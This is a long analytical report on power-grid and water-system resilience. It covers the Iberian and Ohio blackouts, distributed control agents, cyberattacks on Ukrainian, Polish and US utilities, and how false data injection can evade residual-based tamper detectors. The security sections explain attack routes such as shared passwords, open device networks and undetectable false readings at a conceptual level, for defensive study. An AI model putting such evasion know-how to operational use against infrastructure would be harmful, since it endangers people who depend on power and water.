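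Power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate twice in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but these measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
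| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
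| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, trips | |

Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade site. Some regions of Spain had no power for 16 hours.

Several of the failures were local. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to output. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) will absorb only 10 when its output drops to 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. The reductions in output from 12:32 onwards therefore raised the voltage before anything had tripped.

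Protection settings made the Iberian outage worse. When the Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage, the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems, which is within the normal European limit of 420 kV. The relay was measuring the other side of the transformer, where the voltage was too high. Elsewhere, some plants had trip thresholds below the required level, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules, but that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. The plants' owners told the panel that they had no fault recordings, according to WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

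Centralised control also failed. Control-room staff switched Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in service, and there was no time to connect the rest. Spanish rules let the grid run at up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, which left almost no margin between a permitted voltage and a mass disconnection. Operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports, and local network companies had no output data for solar systems below 1 MW, many of which also tripped.

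Who deserves most of the blame for the blackout is still disputed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and suggests that so many can impair operators' awareness of the grid. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, maintains that it "did not fail".

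### What would have held the voltage down

The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators, would not have. Automatic load shedding operated as designed, but it was designed to respond to falling frequency. EPRI notes that when voltage is already too high, cutting demand tends to raise it further.

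If renewable plants had adjusted their reactive power to the local voltage, they would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose, without a message from a control room. The equipment could do this, but Spain had not used the capability despite requiring it for many years (EPRI, 2025). UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the operator was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. Spain changed the rules in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

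Reactors can also switch automatically. In France, local controllers switch about half of this type of equipment. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse.

A faster control room might also have been enough. At normal SCADA polling rates, software could have read the grid at least three times in the 19 seconds between the Granada and Badajoz trips, and more times in the minute before. Only three seconds remained after Badajoz, too few for a decision from the centre. The panel recommends voltage control at the generators and automatic reactors, and T&D World reports that the panel also wants operators to explore centralised or zone-based voltage regulation. These measures are compatible, since a centre can choose set points that local devices then hold.

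None of this requires a controller that changes its own rule. An inverter in the self-adjusting volt-VAR mode might have done slightly worse than one with a fixed rule, because voltages had been high at many Spanish sites that morning and would have raised its reference voltage. The Iberian blackout is therefore good evidence for fast local voltage control, but not for self-adaptation.

### Ohio in 2003

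The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario began much more slowly. At about 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without alerting the operators, who went on using screens that looked normal. The first of FirstEnergy's 345 kV lines to fail touched a tree and tripped at 15:05:41, according to BTW Media. Two more followed in the next 36 minutes. The joint US-Canadian task force found that the first line was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, so the main problem at that stage was untrimmed trees.

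Each loss moved power onto the remaining lines, as in the three-line example. Just before 16:06, a relay on another 345 kV line measured low voltage and high current and tripped the line as it would for a short circuit, although there was none. The cascade then spread through eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes and cut off power to some 50 million people.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported the final investigation's finding that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its own system around Cleveland. The task force estimated that the utility needed to cut about 1,500 MW, roughly 2 per cent of the 61,800 MW that the blackout interrupted. But FirstEnergy did not understand the condition of its system.

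Local devices could have contained the 2003 blackout early on, but they later spread it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". With working alarms and good procedures, a central control room would have had an hour to respond. Local relays that cut demand when voltage falls would not have needed the alarms. Other local relays later turned an Ohio problem into a regional one, although they were protecting their own lines correctly by their own settings.

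### One setting in thousands of devices

The usual argument for many controllers, that one can fail without much harm, holds only if they fail independently. Take a hundred solar plants of 20 MW, each with a 1 per cent chance of tripping wrongly during a disturbance. If the faults are independent, the average loss is one plant, or 20 MW, and the chance of losing ten or more plants is below one in ten million. If all hundred share a faulty setting that a disturbance has a 1 per cent chance of triggering, the average loss is still 20 MW, but it comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing all 2,000 MW at once. This is a common-mode failure, and adding more devices of the same type makes it larger.

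Germany found a rule that could have made small solar systems spread a failure, and changed it before it did any damage. Until 2011, the rule required these systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, slightly above the European norm of 50 Hz. Frequency rises when generation exceeds demand, so disconnecting a few systems helps to correct it. But by then, German engineers estimated that about 9,000 MW of solar power could disconnect at the same instant on a sunny day, while the whole of continental Europe kept 3,000 MW of fast reserve. Losing that much generation at once would have turned a mild surplus into a severe shortage. From 2012, the government required changes to about 315,000 installations. New systems either reduced their output gradually as frequency rose or had disconnection thresholds spread over a range, so that they would not all disconnect together.

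Sharing software among controllers can make a failure larger but also easier to repair. During the Blue Cut fire in California in August 2016, smoke and flames caused short circuits on transmission lines, and nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped during one of them. NERC investigated and found that many of the inverters had calculated the frequency from a waveform that was distorted for a fraction of a second, got a value below 57 Hz and tripped. The real frequency never fell below about 59.8 Hz. Other inverters stopped because the voltage briefly left their permitted range. The main remedy for the false frequency readings was a short delay before tripping, which the manufacturer could install across its fleet as a software change.

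In May 2021, a fault at a gas plant near Odessa, Texas, cut solar output by about 1,100 MW, including at plants up to 200 miles away. In June 2022, another fault in the same area cut solar output by about 1,700 MW and conventional output by more than 800 MW. NERC traced the solar losses to several causes, including overvoltage and overcurrent protection and inverters that lost track of the grid's waveform. Buying inverters from several manufacturers would not by itself have prevented the losses, because the same electrical disturbance reached all the inverters and they failed for different reasons.

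Self-adapting controllers might reduce the risk of many devices reacting the same way at once if each one developed its own settings from local conditions. But if a manufacturer trained them all in the same simulator or with the same reward, thousands of them might share a flaw that is harder to find. An engineer could read Germany's 50.2 Hz threshold in a rulebook and estimate its effect from the number of installations, but no such document lists the flaws that trained networks have in common.

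### Simulated agents against cascades

Hines and Talukdar (2007), in *Controlling cascading failures with cooperative autonomous agents*, examined whether local controllers could be given enough information to stop a cascade that simple relays would spread. They placed a software agent at each of the 118 buses of a standard test network. Each agent could cut demand or generation at its own bus. It measured its neighbourhood, relied on noisy, old data for buses further away, and planned four steps ahead, aiming to remove overloads before a relay tripped.

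The cooperative version addresses the double cut in the three-line example. Each agent works out what it should do and what it expects other agents to do. It then compares plans with the agents that appear to have a part in the solution, and where the plans differ a lot, the agents exchange data and recalculate. They usually agreed after one or two rounds. Across 771 simulations, each run with and without cooperation, cooperating agents did much better. In a typical case, with agents that could see two lines away, cooperating agents removed the overload in the planned four steps, while agents acting alone had not removed it after ten.

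Two years later, Hines and Talukdar (2009), in *Reciprocally altruistic agents for the mitigation of cascading failures in power grids*, tested their agents on a 300-bus network with larger disturbances. They made ten heavily loaded versions of the network and applied ten random sets of 4 to 15 line outages to each. Without emergency control, the average cascade cut off 7,593 MW, or 32.6 per cent of demand. The agents now considered their neighbours' costs as well as their own when choosing an action. As the neighbourhood widened, the average blackout shrank towards the size achieved by a single controller with perfect information. With negotiation, the agents came close to that result, but they exchanged many more messages.

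In one case with seven lines out, the ideal central controller prevented a nearly total blackout by cutting 100 MW, or 0.43 per cent of demand. It had to cut 164 MW when it could not adjust generator voltages.

These simulation results support distributed control only when the controllers communicate, and the agents did not learn or adapt their rules in service. The simulations also assumed that the network almost settles between decisions. In the 2007 paper, Hines and Talukdar warn that their agents might spread the problem in a very fast cascade, when voltages and currents fluctuate rapidly. They suggest that each agent should first judge from local measurements whether it can handle the conditions.

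The 2009 design would have had difficulty containing the Iberian blackout. Its agents made one decision per second, and only three seconds passed between the Badajoz trips and the loss of synchronism. A larger problem is that the agents calculated risk only from excessive currents and low voltages. On lightly loaded lines with high voltage, they would have calculated a risk of zero and done nothing. Engineers could add a term for high voltage now, but in 2009 nobody had seen a cascade of that kind in Europe.

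### Fewer small blackouts, more large ones

Even if the agents work and blackouts become less frequent, the risk of a very large one does not necessarily fall. In US records, the distribution of blackout sizes is closer to a power law than to a normal or exponential distribution, so large blackouts are much more common than either of those would predict. If blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, for example, those between 1,000 and 10,000 MW contribute as much to the total loss as all those between 100 and 1,000 MW.

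Carreras, Lynch, Newman and Dobson examined blackout prevention in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003), using a model that simulates a grid over many years. Demand grows slowly, lines fail at random, and overloaded lines may trip and start a cascade. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were involved. Growing demand brings the grid closer to its limits and the upgrades restore some margin, so the grid settles at a loading where blackouts of all sizes occur.

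The researchers then tested measures against blackouts. One let operators resolve any overload that affected only a few lines. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. Carreras and colleagues explain that small blackouts relieve stress on the grid and lead to investment. Without them, more of the grid can drift close to its limits, so many lines are ready to fail together when a disturbance is too large for the operators. Putting out every small forest fire has a similar effect.

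The result comes from a simplified model and depends on how utilities respond to better controllers. If a utility installs them and keeps its old safety margins, the mechanism largely disappears. But utilities have a strong financial reason to reduce those margins. Hines and Talukdar (2007) list more intensive use of existing lines as a second benefit of their agents, because a grid that responds better to disturbances could run with smaller margins. They estimate that agents across the eastern US grid would cost $68 million a year and save $400 million if they halved the frequency of large blackouts. The halving is an assumption, and a utility that reduced its margins might not achieve it.

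### Feeders that restore themselves

The longest field experience with automatic local action comes from distribution feeders, where the stakes are lower. Suppose a feeder supplies 1,000 customers in four equal sections, with switches between adjacent sections and a normally open switch to a neighbouring feeder at the far end. A branch falls on the second section, the breaker at the substation opens, and all 1,000 customers lose power. Automatic switches isolate the second section. The substation then supplies the first section again and the neighbouring feeder supplies the third and fourth, so only the 250 customers on the second section have to wait for a repair crew.

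Automatic restoration logic can run in a control-room computer or in the switches, which then exchange data with their neighbours. *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (US Department of Energy, 2014) reports results from five utilities with such systems. Automatic restoration reduced the number of customers interrupted in an outage by up to 45 per cent and the customer-minutes lost by up to 51 per cent. Chattanooga's utility, EPB, used about 1,200 switches that coordinate with one another. The department credits them with roughly halving the number of customers who had long outages after a severe storm in July 2012, and with shortening the full restoration by up to 17 hours.

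The pooled figures show that automatic switching with fixed rules works in ordinary service, where it reduces the size of common, small failures. Carreras and colleagues warn against extrapolating this type of improvement to large failures. The figures are weak evidence on whether the central or the distributed version works better, because the utilities also differed in their networks, weather and number of switches.

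A self-healing feeder can also pass on an overload. If the neighbouring feeder has 3 MW to spare and two damaged feeders each transfer 3 MW to it, its breaker may trip and cut off all three. The switch controllers therefore have to check how much capacity is left and reserve it before closing the switches. This repeats the double action in the three-line example, except that the two controllers add too much load instead of removing too much.

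### From power to water in Texas

A cascade can cross from one network into another. Early on 15 February 2021, during a severe freeze, Texas lost so much generation that frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, relays could have disconnected many of the remaining generators. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered utilities to cut demand, eventually by 20,000 MW, and the grid did not collapse. The joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator found that some of these cuts also took power from gas wells and pipelines that supplied the power stations, because nobody had registered those wells and pipelines as critical.

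Water utilities lost power as well. Pumps and treatment plants without enough backup generation stopped, while pipes burst in unheated buildings and residents left taps running to keep their pipes from freezing. If a district normally uses 500 cubic metres an hour, a 6,000 cubic metre tank lasts twelve hours without pumping, but only six if leaks double the outflow. Dirty water can seep into the mains through cracks when pressure falls too low, so Texas utilities must tell customers to boil their water when pressure drops below 20 pounds per square inch. More than 14 million people, about half the state's population, were under such notices.

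The central decision that prevented a complete collapse of the grid also helped to empty the tanks. Local tank controllers could have done little about that, because a pump that starts when the level is low needs electricity, and when power returns it may send water straight into broken pipes. Controllers that shared flow readings could have found the leaking districts and closed valves to them, saving water for hospitals and fire hydrants. Later in 2021, Texas instead passed a law requiring many water utilities to plan for keeping their mains at 20 pounds per square inch through a power cut of more than 24 hours, with backup generators as one of the permitted means.

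## Are many controllers harder to attack than one control centre?

An attacker, unlike a storm or a software fault, can look for the weakness that gives access to the most equipment. In a centralised system the obvious target is the control room, which can send commands to every site. Moving decisions into many controllers removes that target, but every controller with a communication link is another possible way in.

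Suppose a utility has 30 sites, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each. The outcome depends on what the sites have in common.

| Arrangement | Chance of reaching at least one site | Chance of reaching all 30 | Average number reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate passwords, no links between sites | 79% | Practically zero | 1.5 |
| The same password everywhere | 5% | 5% | 1.5 |
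| Separate passwords, but an intruder at one site can take over the rest | 79% | 79% | 23.6 |
| One control room that commands all 30 | 5% | 5% | 1.5 |

If 30 controllers share a password, they are as easy to take over as one control room. If an open network connects them, they are far easier to take over, because an attacker needs to breach only the weakest site. The calculation assumes that the control room has the same 5 per cent chance of being taken over as a remote site. This probably overstates the control room's risk, since a utility can afford to defend one building better than 30.

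### Ukraine's control rooms in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity distributors, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US government programme on industrial cybersecurity. About 225,000 customers lost power. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff watching helplessly as the intruders disabled one substation after another.

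The attackers had spent months inside the distributors' networks, where remote logins required only a password. They then used the operators' own consoles to open breakers at the substations. The substations carried out the commands because they arrived over the usual link in the usual form. Afterwards the attackers damaged communication equipment at the substations and erased control-room computers, so operators could not close the breakers again remotely.

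The breakers and lines were undamaged, and the distributors still had crews who knew how to operate the breakers by hand. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that one distributor lost 30 substations for three hours and switched to manual operation. All customers had power again within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover. The distributors were still working under restrictions two months later, when ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, published *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

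Each distributor had its own control room, so the attackers had to break in three times to reach those 225,000 customers. But each break-in gave them control of every substation that the control room could operate.

### Thirty substations in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Each farm feeds the grid through a normally unstaffed substation, where a field controller reports to the distribution company and carries out its commands. The attackers disabled these controllers, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely, but the wind turbines and solar panels kept generating.

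Every farm had a remote-access gateway that was open to the internet and required only a password. CERT Polska had information that companies in the industry often reuse accounts across many sites. Behind the gateways, the attackers found default passwords on field controllers from two manufacturers and on communication equipment from a third, so buying from several suppliers gave the farms little protection.

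At some farms, the local operating computer survived because it had its own password, which the attackers failed to guess. The attack also appears to have been partly automatic, and within any one part of a network it stopped at the first device where it failed. One changed password may therefore have protected several other devices.

CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. This is good evidence that using many small sites can limit the size of a failure. If the farms averaged 30 megawatts (MW), together they would supply 900 MW, less than a third of the 3,000 MW of fast reserve that continental Europe keeps. But if 100 farms of that size shared the same passwords, an attacker could shut them all down and remove as much power as the whole reserve could replace.

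Continued generation is weaker evidence, because the attackers had enough access to put it at risk. In Ukraine they opened the breakers before cutting the communication link, whereas in Poland they cut the link and left the plant as it was. At two sites they also disabled protection relays. If a short circuit had occurred there before anyone replaced the relays, a breaker further away might have had to clear it, cutting off more of the network.

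The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. They had administrator rights on its network, and CERT Polska found traces of intruders going back to March. But the plant's security software detected changes to files and halted the destruction on more than 100 computers. A large site with active monitoring stopped most of an attack on the same day that 30 unstaffed substations failed to. This supports the argument for a well-defended centre, although the plant had failed to remove the intruders for months.

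CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of Static Tundra, a group the FBI links to Russia's security service, the FSB. CERT Polska could not establish whether Sandworm, a group that has attacked Ukraine's energy companies, took part.

### From a wind farm to a heating plant

In August 2026 the Polish team disclosed another attack from the same morning, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to one of the wind farms.

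The equipment at the wind farm and the heating plant belonged to different owners, and the two sites had no business with each other, but both had a device on the private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with its sites. The company had protected its control room carefully, accepting data from substations only over a simple serial link, which makes it hard for an intruder to reach it from a substation. But the company had set no rules for the management side of the mobile routers, and any device on the network could contact any other. From the wind farm, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password, and used it to enter the plant's control network. They then tried to log in to the plant's firewall, but failed.

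After exploring for a week, the attackers stopped three of the plant's controllers and locked them with passwords. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, operators began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Contractors were working at the plant that day, and its staff first assumed that one of them had made a mistake. CERT Polska opened an investigation only because it knew about the other attacks, and needed more than three months to reconstruct the route. A plant looking only at its own records would probably never have found it. CERT Polska found that the misconfiguration was common among the Polish companies it surveyed, and believes that similar networks are widely used abroad.

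This is the open network from the table. The distribution company's network connected sites that depended on being separate, even though it had no operator and made no decisions.

### American water utilities

On 26 July 2026, attackers began locking water utilities in Minnesota out of their field controllers, and other states soon reported the same. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, observed attacks on more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July, mostly through controllers wired directly to a cellular modem (quoted in Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, 2026). The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could not see or command their equipment. In its alert of 30 July, CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had issued boil-water notices and some were operating manually for a sustained period.

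According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the effects of the attacks included flooding and lost pressure. At least one utility found altered control programs at several sites. Altered programs are more worrying than a lockout because equipment may appear to work normally.

*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) describes very different outcomes in two Minnesota cities. In Braham (population about 1,700), the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator found on Monday morning that the plant's pump was not working. The city had only the water in its tower and asked residents to use less for a few hours. In Plymouth (population about 80,000),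 the attack cut communications with the equipment, but crews kept it running, and the city reported no effect on water levels or quality.

The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attribute such differences partly to whether staff could switch to manual operation, and partly to whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it. The second factor matters for any plan to distribute control, because moving decisions out of the control room puts more of them in controllers that run equipment. A utility that loses one of these controllers may lose the pump as well as information about it.

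By late August, CISA had confirmed attacks in at least 12 states and judged that none had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That is a fair description of the national effect, but not of the effect on a town under a boil-water notice. The national effect was limited partly because each American water utility has its own tanks, pumps and staff, so a failure in Braham does not lower the pressure in Plymouth.

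The utilities had separate owners but were similar enough for one method of attack to work many times. The FBI had seen the attacks on only two series of controllers, both from Rockwell Automation. It also found that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims. *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reproduces a count by the think tank CSIS, in which 36 of the 51 attacks that could be located by state were in Minnesota. This might be because a contractor had many customers there, or because Minnesota reported attacks better.

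Some utilities may not have known they were exposed. CISA warned that vendors and contractors install modems that never appear in a utility's records or security scans. As one remedy, the FBI and EPA suggest moving controllers onto isolated connections such as private mobile networks. The Polish heating plant shows that this helps only if the network also stops its devices from contacting one another.

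### Attribution and AI-generated tools

US intelligence agencies were confident by 10 August that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was behind the water attacks, but had not formally attributed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). President Trump had publicly doubted that Iran was responsible. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* also points to Iran, mostly because the attacks resemble earlier Iranian ones.

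More technical evidence came in November from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) summarises Unit 42's finding that CyberAv3ngers, a group US agencies tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, spent 18 months preparing rented servers with ordinary commercial engineering software. The group needed no custom malware. On 4 December, Geller reported that the targeting had resumed and that researchers now considered the attackers more capable (*Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, 2026).

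AI's role is less clear. On 19 August, NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to study Siemens controllers in the United States and develop ways of exploiting them. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) connects these scripts with the water attacks. But the NSA describes reconnaissance and preparation, and at the end of July the FBI had seen attacks only on Rockwell equipment, so the scripts may belong to a later stage of the same campaign or to a different one. In Poland, CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of a file-destroying script that the attackers used against a manufacturer on the same day, though the script's main shortcut made it run more slowly.

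Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and knowledge an attacker needs to understand specialised equipment. This weakens one of the main defences of a distributed system, the variety of its controllers. Suppose a network has ten types of controller and an attacker needs two months to learn each. Learning all ten would take 20 months, or 20 days if AI cut the time to two days each. Using a different password for each controller still helps, because knowing how a controller works does not reveal its password.

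### The supplier as a hidden centre

Many owners connect their solar inverters to the manufacturer's cloud service, which shows them how much power their panels produce. The manufacturer uses the same connection to install software updates. One company may therefore be able to change how hundreds of thousands of inverters in a region behave, even though each inverter controls its own operation.

This access is useful. In 2015 the US manufacturer Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii, mostly within a day, so that they would stay connected through larger disturbances. Visiting every roof would have taken months. In November 2024, after a dispute over distribution rights, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in American homes and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. Whether by a remote command or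 a built-in check, the manufacturer had enforced its policy by disabling equipment that other people owned.

Neither case was an attack, and no publicly known attack has caused a blackout through a supplier's cloud. The concern is how much generating capacity a single break-in could affect. If a manufacturer can update 300,000 home inverters of 10 kW each, one stolen account could affect 3,000 MW, as much as continental Europe's fast reserve. Attackers would need to break into a hundred of the 30 MW farms to affect the same capacity.

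Self-adapting controllers could make the supplier more or less important, depending on where they learn. If the manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet and sends out a retrained rule every night, its training server has as much influence as a control room, and the utility may have no authority over it. An inverter that tunes itself from its own voltage record, as in Dong and Cui's simulations, can learn without a connection to the manufacturer, but it would still need one for security fixes unless someone installed them on site. Manufacturers can limit the damage from a malicious update by updating the fleet in stages. If they updated 5 per cent of it a day, a malicious update would affect 150 MW on the first day, and the utility would have a chance to notice before the second.

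### What limited the damage

Exposure to the internet explains most of the break-ins. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies water to about 135,000 people, was largely safe from the July attacks because it has kept its controls disconnected since 2001, against repeated advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that authorities knew of no related attacks in Indiana, Maryland or New York, which have recent laws requiring cybersecurity assessments of water systems. This is weak evidence that the laws work, because attacks on 12 of the 50 states chosen at random would have a 43 per cent chance of missing all three.

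Decentralised controllers can most easily do without outside connections. Distributed controllers need to communicate with their neighbours, but the links they use can be reserved for that communication and kept off the internet.

In every case, having many sites did little to keep attackers out. They reached dozens of substations or water systems within a day or two, because the sites used the same passwords or equipment, or were connected in the same way. Having many sites did limit the consequences, as long as each was small and the attackers reached only a small part of the total. The consequences are limited in the same way when attackers reach a single plant on a large grid. Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers shut down a British power plant for four days without affecting the country's wider supply.

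Manual operation limited the harm in Ukraine and in Plymouth, but it depends on having enough people. Ukrainian crews could visit about 50 substations in an afternoon and evening. Nobody can send crews to 300,000 roofs, so small devices need a safe way to run, such as a fixed rule that nobody can overwrite remotely, when they lose contact or receive a nonsensical command.

Recovery in Poland also relied on saved copies of the controllers' programs. All the controllers in these attacks appear to have had fixed rules, so a copy saved the previous year was as good as a recent one. For a self-adapting controller, an old copy lacks everything learned since, and a recent one may include the attacker's changes. The utility would need to keep an approved starting rule for each site and know that the network can run safely while hundreds of controllers return to their starting rules at the same time.

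Many controllers are therefore harder to attack than one control centre when an intruder has to break into each of them separately. Neither the Polish farms nor the American water utilities met that condition. Their customers' protection came mostly from local equipment and staff that could carry on alone, which a centralised system can also have.

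## Can tampering be detected when controllers keep changing?

Most methods for detecting tampering compare each reading with the value predicted by a model of the system's physics, and raise an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is too large. Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, and its meters show 50 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 30 flowing out. The level should rise by 20 centimetres in an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, the residual is 20 centimetres. Ordinary sensor errors also produce residuals, so engineers have to choose a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one lets small manipulations pass.

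Grid control rooms run a similar test on readings taken at the same moment. Software finds the grid state x̂ that best fits all the meter readings z. The matrix H converts a state into the readings it should produce, and the alarm sounds if the size of z − Hx̂ exceeds the threshold.

### Readings that leave no residual

Suppose meters on two pipes read 30 and 20 litres a second, and a meter on the main where they join reads 50. If an attacker changes the second reading to 30, the readings no longer add up. The closest set that does add up is 26.7, 26.7 and 53.3, so each reading has a residual, or difference from that set, of 3.3. But if the attacker also changes the main's reading to 60, the readings add up again and every residual is zero.

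Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. If an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, the residual does not change when

a = Hc

for some c. In other words, the test cannot detect false readings that match a possible physical state. In most of their simulations on a 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, changing 10 meters was enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. But the attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes often, and needs access to meters that are mostly at protected sites. The theorem also covers only a linear approximation of the grid, and an experienced operator might notice that something is wrong.

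*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) extended the result to readings over time. An attack u is undetectable if y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t, where y stands for the readings and x₁ and x₂ are two starting states. The readings under attack then match those of an untouched system that started in a different state. An attack is much harder to hide from a monitor that also checks how readings change over time than from one that only compares simultaneous readings, because the false readings have to obey the physics throughout. It is still possible, and the paper gives an example on a standard model of a water network, in which the attacker steals water from a reservoir without leaving a residual. An attacker can also hide a small manipulation in normal sensor noise.

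Detecting an attack does not necessarily locate it. In the pipe example with one false reading, all three meters have the same residual, so the residuals do not show which meter is wrong. In the second part of their work, Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that finding the corrupted components is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every large network. A utility may therefore know that someone is tampering with its network but not which controller to disconnect.

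### What central and local detectors can see

A local detector's readings depend partly on neighbouring sites, whose influence is unknown without outside information. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) models a detector that removes from its readings everything a neighbour's influence could explain and tests what remains. It misses any attack that affects the site in the same way as a neighbour would. For example, a hijacked inverter that pulls down the voltage may look like a factory starting up further along the feeder.

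A central detector has a model of the whole network, so it doesn't have this problem. However, Anguluri and colleagues found that local detectors can do better in some cases. Suppose a utility has 50 sites with two readings each, and sets its alarms so that each round of checks has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. An attack shifts both readings at one site by 2.24 times their usual random error. A central test that adds up the squared residuals of all 100 readings has about an 18 per cent chance of detecting the attack, because the random errors in the other 98 readings obscure it. With a separate test at each site, the chance of an alarm is about 38 per cent. If the attack instead shifts all 100 readings by 0.7 times their random error, the central test detects it about 90 per cent of the time and the separate tests only about 30 per cent. A control room could run both kinds of test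 on the same data, so these results support testing sites separately but don't justify removing the centre.

Data from neighbouring sites can also reveal manipulation that is invisible at the site itself. Suppose attackers control a pumping station and forge all its readings, which show 50 cubic metres an hour going to the next site. The forged readings are consistent with one another, but the next site's own flow meter measures only 30. *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems* (Barboni and Parisini, 2020) applies this idea to attacks that conceal their effects from a conventional central detector. Its distributed detectors reveal such attacks by combining local models with data from neighbours. In the pumping example, comparing the two sites' readings fails if the attackers also control the second meter.

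Local detectors can match a central one if they exchange enough data. Pasqualetti and colleagues divided a 118-bus grid into five areas, each with a control centre that repeatedly sent its estimates to neighbouring centres. With each round of messages, the result came closer to that of a single central detector. In a simulation with 100 rounds, the centres detected false readings from the generators in one area. The exchange also gives eavesdroppers more data to intercept. *Privacy and Security Trade-off in Interconnected Systems* (2024) examines the conflict between detecting attacks on neighbours and adding noise to messages to keep them private.

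Controllers can also use data from their peers to replace a suspicious command. In *Data-driven cyber attack detection and mitigation*, a dissertation from Iowa State University, a generator whose command from the control centre is missing or abnormal estimates the correct one from the commands that other generators received. This works only if attackers have compromised fewer than half of the generators. It does not help against false measurements, because they cause the control centre to calculate wrong commands for every generator.

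### Reaching agreement when one controller is hostile

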